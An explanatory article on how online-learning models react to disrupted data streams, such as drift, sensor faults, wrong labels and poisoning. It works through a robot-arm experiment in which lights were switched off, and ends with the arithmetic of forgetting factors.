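# How disruptions to the data stream affect models that learn online, and how such models recover

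## Online learning and the ways its data can be disrupted

Online learning is a form of machine learning in which a model makes a prediction on each new example and then updates itself once the outcome arrives. The examples form a data stream, a time-ordered sequence of inputs and labels, where a label is the correct answer for an input. Models for fraud detection, electricity forecasting, and choosing advertisements and videos often keep training on such streams while in use, because the patterns they rely on change. However, this constant updating means that when a sensor breaks, a program delivers the wrong numbers, or people abruptly change what they do, the model both predicts badly and trains on the disturbed data.

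### The learning loop

Each turn of the loop has four steps. An input x arrives, such as a record of who is looking at a web page and which advertisement is on it. The model computes a prediction, say a 3% chance of a click. Then the outcome y arrives, showing whether the person clicked. Finally, the training algorithm compares the prediction with the outcome and shifts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. In the most common version, stochastic gradient descent, the algorithm multiplies the gradient of the loss on that single example by a small step size and subtracts the result from the parameters. The loss measures how wrong the prediction was, and the gradient shows how the loss varies with each parameter. The updated model then handles the next input.

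Engineers train a frozen model once on a stored dataset, and its parameters do not change afterwards. Periodic retraining lies between this and online learning. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes this practice at a large technology company, where every few hours or days a job trains a new version of the model on the latest block of logged data, tests it on a small held-out part, and deploys it if it passes. Engineers can look for faults between collecting the data and training on it, but they have much less time to do so with an online model.

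Large systems mix these arrangements. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, that trains first on historical data and then, after deployment, on live data. A training copy of the model learns from clicks and likes as they arrive, and about once a minute it sends its most changeable parameters to the copy that serves users. To measure the effect of update frequency, the team took seven days of public advertising data, trained on the first five and simulated live service over the last two. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked advertisement above a randomly chosen unclicked one. The model scored about 79.4% without updates, 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates and 79.80% with half-hourly ones. The gain was far larger in a live test on one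 of the company's own advertising models, between 14% and 18% on each of seven days, so the value of online training evidently varies a great deal from one stream to another.

The order of the steps also provides a way to score the model. Each prediction comes before the model has trained on that example, so every example can serve first as a test and then as training material. This is test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential (short for "predictive sequential") after a 1984 proposal by the statistician A. P. Dawid. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, define the prequential error after i examples as the plain average of the losses so far:

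P(i) = (1/i) × [L(y₁, ŷ₁) + … + L(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)]

Here ŷ is the prediction, and in the simplest case L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. They rule out cross-validation, the standard method for fixed datasets, because it assumes independent examples from a source that never changes.

A plain average of the loss over the whole stream is slow to show that a model has started to fail. If a model errs on 5% of its first 100,000 examples and then on half of the next 1,000, its running error rises only from 5% to about 5.4%. Gama and colleagues therefore recommend averaging over a window of recent examples or using a fading factor α, slightly below 1, that shrinks the weight of every past loss at each step. The weights then add up to about 1/(1 − α), so α = 0.999 gives a score based on roughly the last 1,000 examples. The same arithmetic applies to models that discount old data as they learn,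 where 1/(1 − α) is the memory length, roughly the number of recent examples that determine the current model.

*A Time-Synchronous Prequential Evaluation Framework for Next-Week Student Disengagement Prediction* (2026) points out that standard test-then-train scoring assumes each outcome arrives before the next case. Outcomes often arrive later than that. For example, a forecast of tomorrow's temperature can't be checked for a day, and by then the model may have issued many more forecasts.

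### How a stream can change

The data in the stream comes from a probability distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of seeing input x with label y. It factors into P(x)P(y|x), where P(x) is how often each input occurs and P(y|x) is how likely each label is given that input. A distribution shift is a change in P(x, y), and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies these shifts by which part changes.

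- In input shift, or covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same: a weather model trained in autumn starts to receive winter data.
- In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y), the typical appearance of each class, stays the same: an epidemic makes a disease more common without altering its symptoms.
- In concept drift, P(y|x) changes, so that the old rule no longer gives the right answer: a new strain appears, and symptoms that used to indicate one illness now indicate another.

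The weather and new-strain examples come from *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026), a survey of the field. Terminology in this literature is loose. Many papers, including *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026), call any change in P(x, y) concept drift. They then distinguish "real" drift, a change in P(y|x), from "virtual" drift, a change in P(x) alone.

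The categories also overlap, since a label shift can change P(y|x) as well. Suppose that 80% of people with influenza cough, and 10% of everyone else. When 5% of patients have influenza, a patient with a cough has about a 30% chance of having it; when 20% have it, the chance is 67%. The best answer for a coughing patient changes from "probably not" to "probably", although the symptoms have stayed the same.

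*When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) argues that input shift may need no handling if the rule relating inputs to outputs stays the same. Khan and Sadaoui warn that such a shift can still reduce accuracy, since the new inputs may be of a kind that was rare in training. The two positions are compatible. A model that had learned the rule correctly for every input would lose no accuracy, but actual models fit the rule only where they have had data. A model trained in autumn, for example, may make poor predictions about a blizzard.

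Shifts also differ in how they unfold over time. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) gives each drift a start, an end and a width, which is the distance between the two. An abrupt drift has zero width, as when a lockdown changes shoppers' behaviour overnight. In a gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist for a while and the new one becomes more common, as when customers move to a new way of paying. Some authors distinguish incremental drift, in which the pattern passes through intermediate stages, as with a slowly changing climate. Recurring drift brings back an earlier pattern, and the standard example is public transport on weekdays and weekends.

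A data stream can also contain a blip, which is a very brief deviation. *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2023), reports that researchers usually class blips as outliers, not drift. The first few examples of a blip look just like the start of an abrupt drift. Only later examples make it possible to distinguish the two, and by then an online model has usually trained on the early ones.

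### Where a disruption enters

A data disruption is a fault in the recording, delivery or labelling of data, so the data can shift even when the world has not changed. The model has access only to the stream, so faults and real events both reach it as changes in the data. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (2025), which considers a mobile network that learns continuously, models a natural disaster as a switch from one data distribution to another. A broken sensor can be modelled in the same way.

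Sensors can fail partially. When a camera loses its lighting, as in an experiment where researchers switched off a robot's lamps, its images get darker but keep some information about the objects in front of it. A stuck sensor is worse, because its readings no longer depend on what it measures. A stuck thermometer might report 21.4 degrees at both noon and midnight while the real temperature rises and falls. Loss of calibration is subtler, because the readings still change with what the sensor measures. If a farm thermometer begins to read two degrees too high, frost still forms at 0 degrees, but it now appears in the data with readings of up to 2. This changes the relation between the recorded input and the label, so the model faces what amounts to concept drift, caused entirely by the instrument.

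The software that carries data from its source to the model can also corrupt good measurements. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a social media app whose newest release has broken audio. The features (individual input quantities) that concern sound are then wrong for everyone who has installed the update, and the model that ranks the news feed may perform worse. Filler values are a common form of this fault. If a program writes 0 where it has no measurement, the model receives "zero seconds of listening", which is a valid value, even though nobody knows how long the person listened. If the program repeats the last value it had, the model receives out-of-date information about the user. Datasets at the company have tens of thousands of features, and Shankar and colleagues report that engineering bugs outside the model developers' control corrupt some of them almost all the time.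 The company already had simple checks on type and range, but they missed many problems.

Not every such bug does damage, and Shankar and colleagues define corruption by its effect on the model. They count a day's data as corrupted if a model retrained on them performs markedly worse the next day, for instance 5% below its average over the previous week. This is practical for an engineer on call, but a real and sudden change in users' behaviour could also meet this definition.

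Labels can be missing, late or wrong. When a label is missing, the model makes a prediction but can't learn from it. Late labels are normal in commerce. Liu and colleagues mention shoppers who buy an item days after seeing it, so their system has to store the original inputs on disk until the purchase is recorded. If a system can't wait and enters "no purchase" in the meantime, the model trains on a negative label for someone who may still buy. Wrong labels are the most insidious because they corrupt the evaluation as well as the training. Test-then-train evaluation compares predictions with the recorded labels, so if a fault consistently swaps two labels, the model will learn the swap and its measured accuracy will recover, even though the predictions of those two labels that are scored as correct are actually wrong.

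In a 2023 review, Moskalenko and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deliberate attack. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that a fixed model gives a wrong output. In poisoning, the attacker alters the training data or the learning process. Poisoning is especially dangerous for models that never stop learning, because the attacker can feed in false examples that imitate concept drift and make the model adapt to a change that has not happened. The reviewers judged that existing drift detectors could not tell imitated drift from real drift.

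Finally, the data may be entirely correct but the world may no longer follow the old rule, as when shoppers stay at home in a pandemic, buyers take up mobile wallets, or fraudsters drop a trick that has stopped working. The model should then learn quickly. The central difficulty of the subject is telling such changes from faulty data, since a miscalibrated thermometer and a change in the climate can produce the same rise in error. The model should keep its old parameters until somebody repairs the thermometer, but abandon them quickly if the climate has changed. Drift detectors, programs that watch a stream for signs of change, can raise an alarm in both cases, but the alarm alone does not distinguish between them.

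### Harm to the prediction and harm to the parameters

Any model is liable to give a bad answer to a bad input. A frozen model's answers are as good as before once the input is good again, but an online model also updates its parameters on the bad input, which can make its later answers worse.

Suppose a model warns of frost using the earlier thermometer, which reads two degrees too high. At first the model misses frosts, because it has learned to expect them at readings of 0 or below. After each missed frost the update raises its threshold, and after enough cold nights it warns correctly at readings of up to 2. This adaptation is useful while the fault lasts, whereas a frozen model would keep missing frosts. When a technician repairs the thermometer, the frozen model is right again from the first night, but the online model warns of frost at a true 1 degree until it has unlearned the correction.

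How far the harm spreads depends on how much of the model each stretch of data can change. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a production system at ByteDance. Such a model consists mostly of embedding tables, which are lists of learned numbers that represent individual users and items. Training changed more than 10% of the embedding tables in a ten-minute window. These changes are a normal part of learning, and accuracy declined quickly when updates stopped and recovered sharply when one arrived. But ten minutes of corrupted data would change just as much of the model.

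Losing data is often much less serious than learning from false data. Liu and colleagues backed up the training copy of their model only once a day, so a machine failure could erase up to a day of learning. They assumed 1,000 machines and a failure rate of 0.01% per machine per day, or one failure every ten days. With 15 million daily users spread evenly across the machines, each failure would lose a day's feedback from about 15,000 people. They observed almost no loss of quality. The affected parameters were at most a day out of date, and no false data had pushed them in the wrong direction.

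The advertising business of Unity, a company best known for its game-development software, shows how expensive the other case can be. GamesIndustry.biz's *Unity revenues up modestly as losses mount in Q2* (2022) reports that in early 2022 the company's ad-targeting tool, Audience Pinpointer, became less accurate and part of its training data lost its value, in part because the company had taken in bad data from a large customer. On Unity's *U Q1 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), management estimated that the two problems together would cost about $110 million that year. The company expected to rebuild the data first, then train and improve the models, and only then win back the revenue. Blocking the bad data would not have been enough, because it had already affected the training set and the tool that depended on it.

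Stopping all updates at the first sign of trouble is not a general solution either. Shankar and colleagues observe that engineers could easily keep every broken model out of service by blocking all retraining, but the model already in service would then quickly go stale.

### Robustness and resilience

When a disruption occurs, a model's accuracy typically drops, stays low for a while, then climbs and settles at a level that may be lower than, equal to or higher than the original. Robustness is the ability to avoid the drop, and resilience is the ability to regain acceptable performance after one. Both depend on what minimum performance is chosen as acceptable. A disruptive event is any event, whether a shift in the world or a fault in the data, that pushes performance below that minimum. *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, describes the system as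 then being in a "disrupted state" until it starts a recovery action. For an online model, that action may simply be the next ordinary update.

A model can have one of these abilities without the other. For example, one model might fall from 95% accuracy to 60% and return to 95% after 200 examples, while another falls from 95% to 85% and stays there. The second is more robust, but the first recovers better. Whether the second model had a disruptive event depends on the lowest accuracy considered acceptable. With a threshold of 80% it had none, and with a threshold of 90% it had one and never recovered. *RESMETRIC* (2025), which presents a software tool for such analyses, therefore reports the maximum drop and the rate of recovery separately. In one of its demonstrations, with the threshold at 80%, a classifier trained once offline was below the threshold the whole time and got worse, while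 the other models stayed above it until near the end of the data. Some researchers prefer a single number, the area under the performance curve, but *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) cautions that the longest or deepest stage dominates this number.

In their review, Moskalenko and colleagues found that researchers understand resilience in very different ways. Some mean robustness to adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to mislead a model, and others mean robustness to hardware faults. Some proposed measures capture how well a system absorbs a disturbance but not how quickly it recovers, while one study of concept drift compared learning algorithms by recovery speed alone. The reviewers want the word to cover noticing the disturbance, degrading gracefully, recovering quickly and coming out improved. The choice of measure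 affects results, since a study that measured only how far performance fell would rank the two imaginary models above in the opposite order to a study that measured only recovery speed.

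## An experiment with a robot whose lights were switched off

Between 2023 and 2025 a research group in northern Italy studied a robot arm that learns online, from a person, to sort coloured objects. The group consisted of Diaeddin Rimawi, Antonio Liotta and Barbara Russo of the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano and Marco Todescato of the research organisation Fraunhofer Italia. They trained the robot under a lamp, switched the lamp off, let the robot adapt to the dark and switched the lamp on again. The robot needed a lot of help when the lamp went off, and it needed help again when the lamp came back on because it had adapted to the dark, just as the frost model had adapted to its faulty thermometer before the repair.

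Rimawi, Liotta and colleagues (2023) set out the plan in *GResilience* before they had any results. They wanted the robot to recover quickly without using much energy, and they expected that losing the lamp or having a second person walk into view would disturb it. The experiments that followed tested the loss of the lamp.

### How the robot learns

The robot, named CORAL, has an arm, a conveyor belt and two sensors. A colour camera above the belt photographs each object, and a depth sensor follows the person's movements. Software cuts the object out of the photograph and computes its colour histogram, a count of the pixels in each range of colour values. The classifier, the part of the system that learns, uses this histogram to compute a probability for each of the red, green and blue boxes. These probabilities add up to 1, and the highest is the model's confidence.

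If the confidence is at least a fixed value K, the arm puts the object in the most probable box. If it is lower, the system prompts the person to place the object, the depth sensor registers the chosen box, and the classifier trains with that box as the label. The person can also step in when the arm picks the wrong box, which switches the robot back to learning. In its ordinary mode, the classifier therefore gets labels only for objects with confidence below K and for errors that the person corrects, whereas most online learners get a label for every example.

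Rimawi, Todescato and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Resilience of Collaborative AI Systems*, set K at 0.40 after considering two other values. Chance is 0.33 for three boxes, and with K = 0.33 the classifier often gave two boxes nearly the same probability. There is also an arithmetical reason why this value can't work: the largest of three numbers that add up to 1 is always at least one third, so the robot would never ask for help. With K = 0.50 it took longer to train. In his 2025 dissertation, *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Rimawi replaced the hand-picked value with a formula for n boxes:

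K = 1/n + 0.5 × 10^−(⌊log₁₀ n⌋ + 1)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. For three boxes the formula gives 0.33 + 0.05, or about 0.38, and for ten boxes it gives 0.105.

Both 0.38 and 0.40 are permissive. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the arm acts. If such probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that they matched the actual frequency of correct answers, the arm would choose the wrong box six times in ten at this level of confidence.

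### Measuring recovery by autonomy

The group measures performance by the autonomous classification ratio, the share of the last five objects that the robot sorted without the person. A program records a 1 for each object the arm sorts and a 0 for each one the person sorts, then averages the last five entries. The list starts with five 0s, so the ratio starts at 0, and it is always a multiple of 0.2.

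Rimawi, Todescato and colleagues use this ratio to divide a run into states.

- The steady state begins when the arm has sorted five objects in a row by itself. The lowest ratio during this state becomes the threshold for acceptable performance.
- The disruptive state begins when the ratio falls to 0 after a disruptive event, so that the person has handled five objects in a row.
- The recovered state requires the ratio to stay at or above the threshold for at least as many objects as the steady state lasted.
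- The final state begins when somebody removes the cause of the disruption. It may contain a second disruptive state and a second steady state.

The ratio is convenient because the system can compute it while running, without an outside judge, but it measures autonomy rather than accuracy. In the 2024 version, the program waits before recording a 1 to give the person time to correct a mistake, so the ratio reflects accuracy to the extent that the person notices errors. The algorithm in *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* records a 1 as soon as the confidence reaches K. Under that rule, a robot that confidently put every red object in the blue box would have a perfect score, and it would not enter the disruptive state because its ratio would never fall. Neither work measures the share of objects that ended up in the right box.

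The threshold has a different weakness because it comes from the same run it is used to judge. One bad stretch early on lowers the standard for everything that follows. In the dissertation, Rimawi notes that if the steady-state minimum were close to 0, the method might accept any later performance. He also reports that the method missed some drops in performance, and asks whether a fall all the way to 0 is the right criterion. He considers these cases rare.

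### What happened when the lamp went off and on

The 2024 paper describes one run of 208 objects, with equal numbers of red, green and blue. A steady state of 34 objects followed the initial training. The ratio fluctuated during this time, which the researchers attributed to small changes such as an object's position on the belt. Its lowest value was 0.40, or two objects in five, and this became the threshold. The threshold equals K only by coincidence, since K applies to the confidence about a single object.

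Then the researchers switched off the lamp. Rimawi, Liotta and colleagues (2023) had already explained in *CAIS-DMA* that darker images produce different histograms from those in the training data. Pixels of a red cube that used to fall into the bright ranges now fall into the dark ones. The cube still belongs in the red box, so this is a data disruption. The person's choices still provide correct labels, from which the classifier can learn what a red cube looks like in the dark.

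The ratio fell to 0. The disruptive state lasted 82 objects, and the ratio was below the threshold for 23 of them (28%) and above it for 59 (72%). The person intervened for 44 of the 82 (54%). The recovered state lasted 37 objects, three more than the required 34. These 37 seem to be part of the 82, because otherwise only 15 of the 208 objects would be left for both the initial training and the second disruption. If so, the robot needed about 45 objects before its performance stayed acceptable.

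The 72% and 54% figures describe the same stretch, though 72% sounds better. With a threshold of 0.40, performance counts as acceptable even when the person places three of every five objects. A robot that acted alone on a random half of its objects would reach 0.40 or more in about 81% of its five-object windows. The unbroken run of 37 acceptable points is better evidence of recovery than the 72%, since random alternation would rarely produce such a long run.

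When the lamp came back on, the ratio collapsed a second time. The robot again had to learn from the person, then entered a second steady state that lasted until the end of the run, at least 40 objects later. The camera, light and objects were all normal once the lamp was back on, so a classifier frozen before the dark period would have worked as well as it had then. The second drop must therefore have come from what the classifier learned in the dark.

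Rimawi and colleagues had noticed this trade-off a year earlier, while building CAIS-DMA, a program that can take over deciding whether the arm or the person should handle an object. The robot's managers can choose whether the classifier trains on the outcomes of these decisions. The robot adapted to the dark faster with training switched on, but was disrupted again after the lamp was repaired. With training off, it relied on CAIS-DMA for longer in the dark but returned to normal faster after the repair. The researchers gave no figures for this comparison and advised managers to simulate both options for their own system. The better choice would depend on how long the lamp stays off, which managers can't know when it fails.

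If the classifier trains on objects that the arm has sorted alone, its only labels are its own predictions. When a prediction is wrong, the classifier trains on the error, and its confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy, which the ratio would show as a recovery.

### Four policies for deciding when to ask

For the dissertation, Rimawi compared four policies for deciding whether the arm or the person handles the next object during a disruption. The internal policy is the usual comparison of confidence with K. The other three also depend on time, carbon emissions and the person's effort, because the project aimed to find recoveries that use little energy.

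The weighted-sum policy gives each of the two actions a score and chooses the higher one:

score = 0.5 × p × N(1/t) + 0.5 × (1 − p) × [N(h) + N(1/c)]

Here p is the confidence, t the expected duration of the action, h the number of human interventions still available, c the expected emissions, and N a scaling that makes the quantities comparable. The score depends mostly on speed when confidence is high, and more on emissions and the remaining interventions when it is low.

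The game policy treats the same conflict as a game between two players. One wants a fast recovery and prefers the arm to act, while the other wants low emissions and prefers to ask the person. Both receive double the payoff if they choose the same action, so each would rather agree on the less preferred action than disagree. The program looks for a pair of choices where neither player would gain by switching if the other didn't. If there are several, it picks the pair with the highest combined payoff.

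The reinforcement-learning policy learns by trial and error which action brings the most reward. The reward is the product of the classifier's confidences since the arm last acted alone, divided by the number of actions in that stretch. It does not depend on whether the object went into the right box. If the confidence stays at 0.4, the first action after the arm has acted alone earns 0.4. If that action was a request to the person, the next one earns only 0.4 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.08. Each autonomous action restarts the calculation, so the formula favours acting alone.

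Rimawi tested each policy in one run on the real robot, starting with an untrained classifier and a steady-state phase of 30 objects. The lamp then went off, and the policy took over until the classifier had made five sufficiently confident decisions in a row. If the robot had not recovered after 60 objects, the lamp was to be switched on anyway. After the repair, the robot returned to its internal policy in every run. The table gives the share of objects that the robot sorted on its own in each phase.

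| Policy | Before the disruption | In the dark | After the repair | Recovered in the dark | Recovered after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 79% | 53% | 49% | yes | yes |
| Weighted sum | 87% | 76% | 39% | no | no |
| Game | 84% | 74% | 43% | yes | yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 91% | 58% | yes | no |

The internal-policy run appears to be the run from the 2024 paper, since both cover 208 objects and Rimawi describes them in nearly the same words. The two publications should therefore not count as independent observations. In the dissertation, *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems*, the person did 47% of the work in the dark and the robot 53%, while in the paper the person did 54%. Somebody may have swapped the labels, or the two works may count slightly different stretches of the run. In either case, the person did about half of the work.

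All four robots did far less on their own after the repair than before the disruption, and Rimawi reports a second drop in performance in all his experiments, real and simulated. But none of the four policies froze the classifier, so there is no direct measurement of how much training in the dark helped while the lamp was off and how much it hurt afterwards.

The weighted-sum robot never recovered, either in the dark or after the repair. Rimawi attributes the later failure to the robot's long training on dark images. This explanation fits the trade-off from 2023, and a classifier that has trained longer on disturbed data should have more to unlearn. But this was a single run, so the result may be due to luck rather than the policy.

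Autonomy and recovery are only loosely connected in the table. The weighted-sum robot sorted 76% of the objects alone in the dark but did not count as recovered, while the internal-policy robot counted as recovered with 53%. After the repair, the reinforcement-learning robot had the highest autonomy of the four and still did not count as recovered. This is partly because recovery requires an unbroken series of acceptable points, and partly because each run sets its own threshold, so a robot with a smooth steady state has to meet a higher standard later. A fixed threshold for all four runs would have made them easier to compare.

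Rimawi ranks the reinforcement-learning policy first. Its autonomy was 77% under the lamp and 91% in the dark, and it is odd that autonomy rose when the robot lost its light. The ratio reached the recovered level as soon as the policy took over, before the classifier could have learned much about dark images. A program that simply ordered the arm to act would produce the same curve, and the policy's reward encourages this. But the ratio stayed acceptable after the policy handed back control, when the classifier had to reach K unaided. So the classifier had become confident in the dark, though the experiment does not establish that it was right. The policy also used a lot of energy, with mean emissions in the dark about two thirds higher than in the steady state of the same run.

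A separate experiment suggests that the robot was still far from fully trained when the lamp went off. To measure electricity use, Rimawi let the robot sort objects for two hours in its usual configuration and for two hours with all its software running on one computer. It handled 247 of 266 objects (93%) alone in the first session and 253 of 275 (92%) in the second. In the steady states in the table, it handled only 77% to 87% alone. A classifier with more practice under the lamp might have set a higher threshold and kept more of its earlier skill through the dark period.

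### A hundred simulated runs of each kind

Single runs leave a lot to chance, so Rimawi repeated the experiment in simulation. The simulator feeds the classifier photographs of objects from the real robot's camera, and the known colour of each object replaces the person's answer. He simulated two disruptions. One was a filter that darkens the images. The other was histogram equalisation, which spreads an image's brightness values more evenly and so changes the features that the classifier uses. This second disruption represents an attack in which someone alters the images on their way from the camera software to the classifier. He ran each combination of four policies and two disruptions 100 times, for a total of 800 runs.

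In simulated darkness, the disruptive state lasted 138 objects on average with the internal policy, 122 with the weighted sum, 118 with the game and 115 with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, the most elaborate policy, thus shortened it by 17% compared with the internal policy, the simplest. With histogram equalisation, the averages were 65, 65, 63 and 62 objects, so the difference between those two policies was three objects.

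The program confirms a recovery only after 30 acceptable objects, so each figure includes at least 30 objects of waiting time. With those 30 subtracted, the best policy cut the average from 108 to 85 objects in the dark and from 35 to 32 after equalisation. The kind of disruption mattered much more than the policy, since even the slowest policy needed fewer than half as many objects to recover from equalisation as the fastest needed in the dark.

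The policies ranked in nearly the same order under both disruptions, which is evidence that reinforcement learning has a real but small advantage. However, a difference of three objects means little unless the individual runs had very similar results. All the runs also used the same collection of photographs, so the 100 repetitions show how much the result varies within this setting, not whether it would hold for other objects, cameras or people. The simulated person always gives the right answer, so the runs don't include the mistakes a tired worker might make.

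Results also differed between the simulated and the real robot. The disruptive state lasted 82 objects in the 2024 run, against an average of 138 in the simulation with the same internal policy. The filter may have been harsher than the real loss of the lamp, or the real run may have been lucky. The difference is clearer with the weighted-sum policy, which shortened the average disruption in simulation but never led to a recovery on the real robot.

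### Repeated disruptions

In a further experiment the data alternated several times between disturbed and normal. Rimawi measured each stretch by its fluctuation ratio, the number of points below the threshold divided by the number at or above it. With only the internal policy, the ratio was 0.35 in the first disruption and 0.36, 1.6 and 1.4 in the next three stretches. Performance was therefore unacceptable about 26% of the time in the first two stretches, and about 62% and 58% of the time in the last two. The robot coped worse with the later changes, including the return to normal light.

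Rimawi attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on new data. Training in the dark overwrites part of what the classifier learned in the light, and vice versa. This accounts well for a drop at every change, but it is less clear why the later drops should be worse, because a classifier that had completely forgotten the light would only be back where it started.

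The training method may be another reason. The classifier learns by stochastic gradient descent with a step size that shrinks during training. This helps the model settle on a good answer when the data stay the same, but it also means that later corrections move the parameters less than earlier ones. A robot that has already been through two changes would then need more examples to adjust to the next. A run with a constant step size could test this, since forgetting alone should produce drops of roughly equal size.

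With the reinforcement-learning policy, the fluctuation ratios in the same four stretches, meaning the share of time that performance was below the threshold, were 0.04, 0.05, 0.17 and 0.03. In the earlier run under the same policy, the robot failed to recover after the repair, but the policy had stopped before the lamp came back on. In the experiment with repeated changes, Rimawi treated every repair as a new disruption and kept the support available throughout. The improvement is far larger than in the simulations of a single disruption. But the fluctuation ratio is calculated from the same record of autonomous actions that the policy's reward encourages, so part of the gain may come from the arm acting alone more often, whether or not it chose the right box.

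## How corrupted data change the model

The robot's second drop came from what its classifier had learned in the dark. How much a stretch of bad data changes a model, and for how long, depends largely on how much weight the training algorithm gives recent examples. For a model that estimates a single average, simple arithmetic gives the exact size and duration of the change. Larger models follow the same pattern only roughly, and they also store other quantities that bad data can corrupt.

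### The weight of a bad stretch

Written as a formula, the update in stochastic gradient descent is

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

Suppose that the model has one parameter, m, its estimate of the average temperature on a farm. The loss on a reading x is ½(m − x)², so the gradient is m − x. With step size η, the updated estimate is m − η(m − x), which equals (1 − η)m + ηx. If α stands for 1 − η, this becomes

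new m = α × old m + (1 − α) × x

Each reading enters with weight 1 − α, and every later update multiplies that weight by α. The last n readings together have the weight

(1 − α)(1 + α + … + αⁿ⁻¹) = 1 − αⁿ

If those n readings are corrupted, 1 − αⁿ is their share of the estimate, and everything before them has the remaining αⁿ. So α is a forgetting factor, and the memory length is again 1/(1 − α). The half-life h, the number of new readings that halves the weight of everything older, follows from α^h = ½:

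h = ln 2 / ln(1/α)

For α = 0.99 the memory length is 100 readings and the half-life is 69.

With a constant step size, the estimate m never converges to the average of a noisy series, because each new reading keeps moving it (*13.3 Temporal Differences*, a textbook section on artint.info). If the step size is instead 1/t at the t-th reading, m is the plain average of all readings so far. According to *Performance Limits of Stochastic Sub-Gradient Learning, Part I* (2015), step sizes that shrink in this way eventually eliminate the noise but also stop the model from adapting.

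A wrongly recorded outcome can reverse the direction of a model's update and make it much larger. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) studies a learner that outputs a set of possible answers, then receives one bit recording whether the set missed the right one. If the target is to miss 10% of the time, the gradient is 0.1 after a hit, which shrinks the learner's sets slightly, and −0.9 after a miss, which enlarges them a lot. When a fault records a hit as a miss, the update goes in the wrong direction and is nine times as large as the correct one.

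### Five hundred bad readings

Suppose the farm model receives 10,000 clean readings and then 500 corrupted ones before a technician repairs the thermometer. If all readings have equal weight, the corrupted ones make up 500 of 10,500, or 4.8%. With α = 0.99, they carry 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, of the total weight, so the model retains almost nothing from before the fault.

After the repair, the fading model recovers faster. It becomes the less contaminated of the two after 306 clean readings, and its corrupted share falls to 1% after 458. The equal-weight model takes 39,500 clean readings to reach 1%, which brings its total to 50,000.

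The usual alternative to fading is a sliding window, which averages only the last W readings. Prati and de Faria (2026) show in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that fading weights give the same random error as an average of (1 + α)/(1 − α) readings. For α = 0.99 that is 199, so a window of 199 makes a fair comparison. The table gives the share of the estimate that comes from corrupted readings.

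| Clean readings since the repair | Equal weights | Fading, α = 0.99 | Window of 199 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 69 | 4.7% | 49.7% | 65.3% |
| 199 | 4.7% | 13.4% | 0% |
| 458 | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 39,500 | 1.0% | practically 0% | 0% |

Bad readings stop affecting the window exactly 199 readings after a fault ends, whereas their effect on the fading estimate shrinks gradually and lasts longer. But the window has to store its 199 readings to drop the oldest each time, and Prati and de Faria note that the result can shift abruptly when a past burst leaves the window. One absurd reading moves the average when it arrives and again when it drops out 199 readings later, even if the current readings are normal. Fading doesn't need to store past readings and has no second jump. However, it is more exposed to a very short fault because it gives the newest readings the most weight.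 Ten bad readings in a row account for 9.6% of the fading estimate, 5.0% of the window average and 0.1% of the equal-weight average.

These percentages measure the weight of the corrupted readings, but the damage also depends on how wrong those readings are. If the thermometer reads two degrees too high, a 4.8% share shifts the estimate by a tenth of a degree. That might never change a frost warning, so it hardly matters that the error takes 39,500 readings to fade. If a program instead writes −999 whenever a reading is missing, and the true average is 10 degrees, the equal-weight estimate falls to −38 and needs about 494,000 clean readings to come back within one degree. The fading estimate falls to about −992 but needs only 688. Exponential forgetting recovers quickly even from enormous errors once they stop, because every 69 clean readings halve the remaining error.

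### The same arithmetic when the world changes

If the 500 unusual readings come from a real and lasting change in the climate, the model should adapt to them. After those readings, the fading model has moved 99.3% of the way to the new conditions, and the equal-weight model 4.8%. The equal-weight model needs 10,000 new readings to give the new conditions half the weight and 990,000 to give them 99%, while the fading model needs 69 and 459. The equal-weight model's long memory protected it from a faulty thermometer, but after a real change it keeps the model wrong for years. The best memory length therefore depends on how often the world changes and how often the data are corrupted.

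A deployed system shows how hard it is to separate corruption from useful adaptation. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a program that chooses how a social network should respond to abusive accounts and retrains its models every day. When a bug appeared, new data showed that one of the responses had a significant negative effect on the cost measures, and the model's coefficients changed significantly at the next retraining. The paper counts this as successful adaptation, which is reasonable while the bug lasts, but the coefficients are out of date once engineers fix it.

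In a larger model, different parts have different half-lives. The learned numbers that represent one user in a recommendation system change only when that user appears. With α = 0.99 per update and a user who accounts for one example in a thousand, the half-life is 69 updates for that user, or about 69,000 examples from the whole stream. If the user's last visit was during the fault, those numbers stay wrong, although nobody may ever need them. Average accuracy can therefore recover long before predictions for users who rarely appear.

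### Optimiser state

Most large neural networks train with Adam, or its variant AdamW, instead of plain gradient descent. For every parameter, these algorithms keep a running average of the gradients, called the first moment, and a running average of the squared gradients, called the second moment. Each update is proportional to the first moment divided by the square root of the second. Typical forgetting factors are 0.9 for the first moment and 0.999 for the second, which give half-lives of 6.6 and 693 steps.

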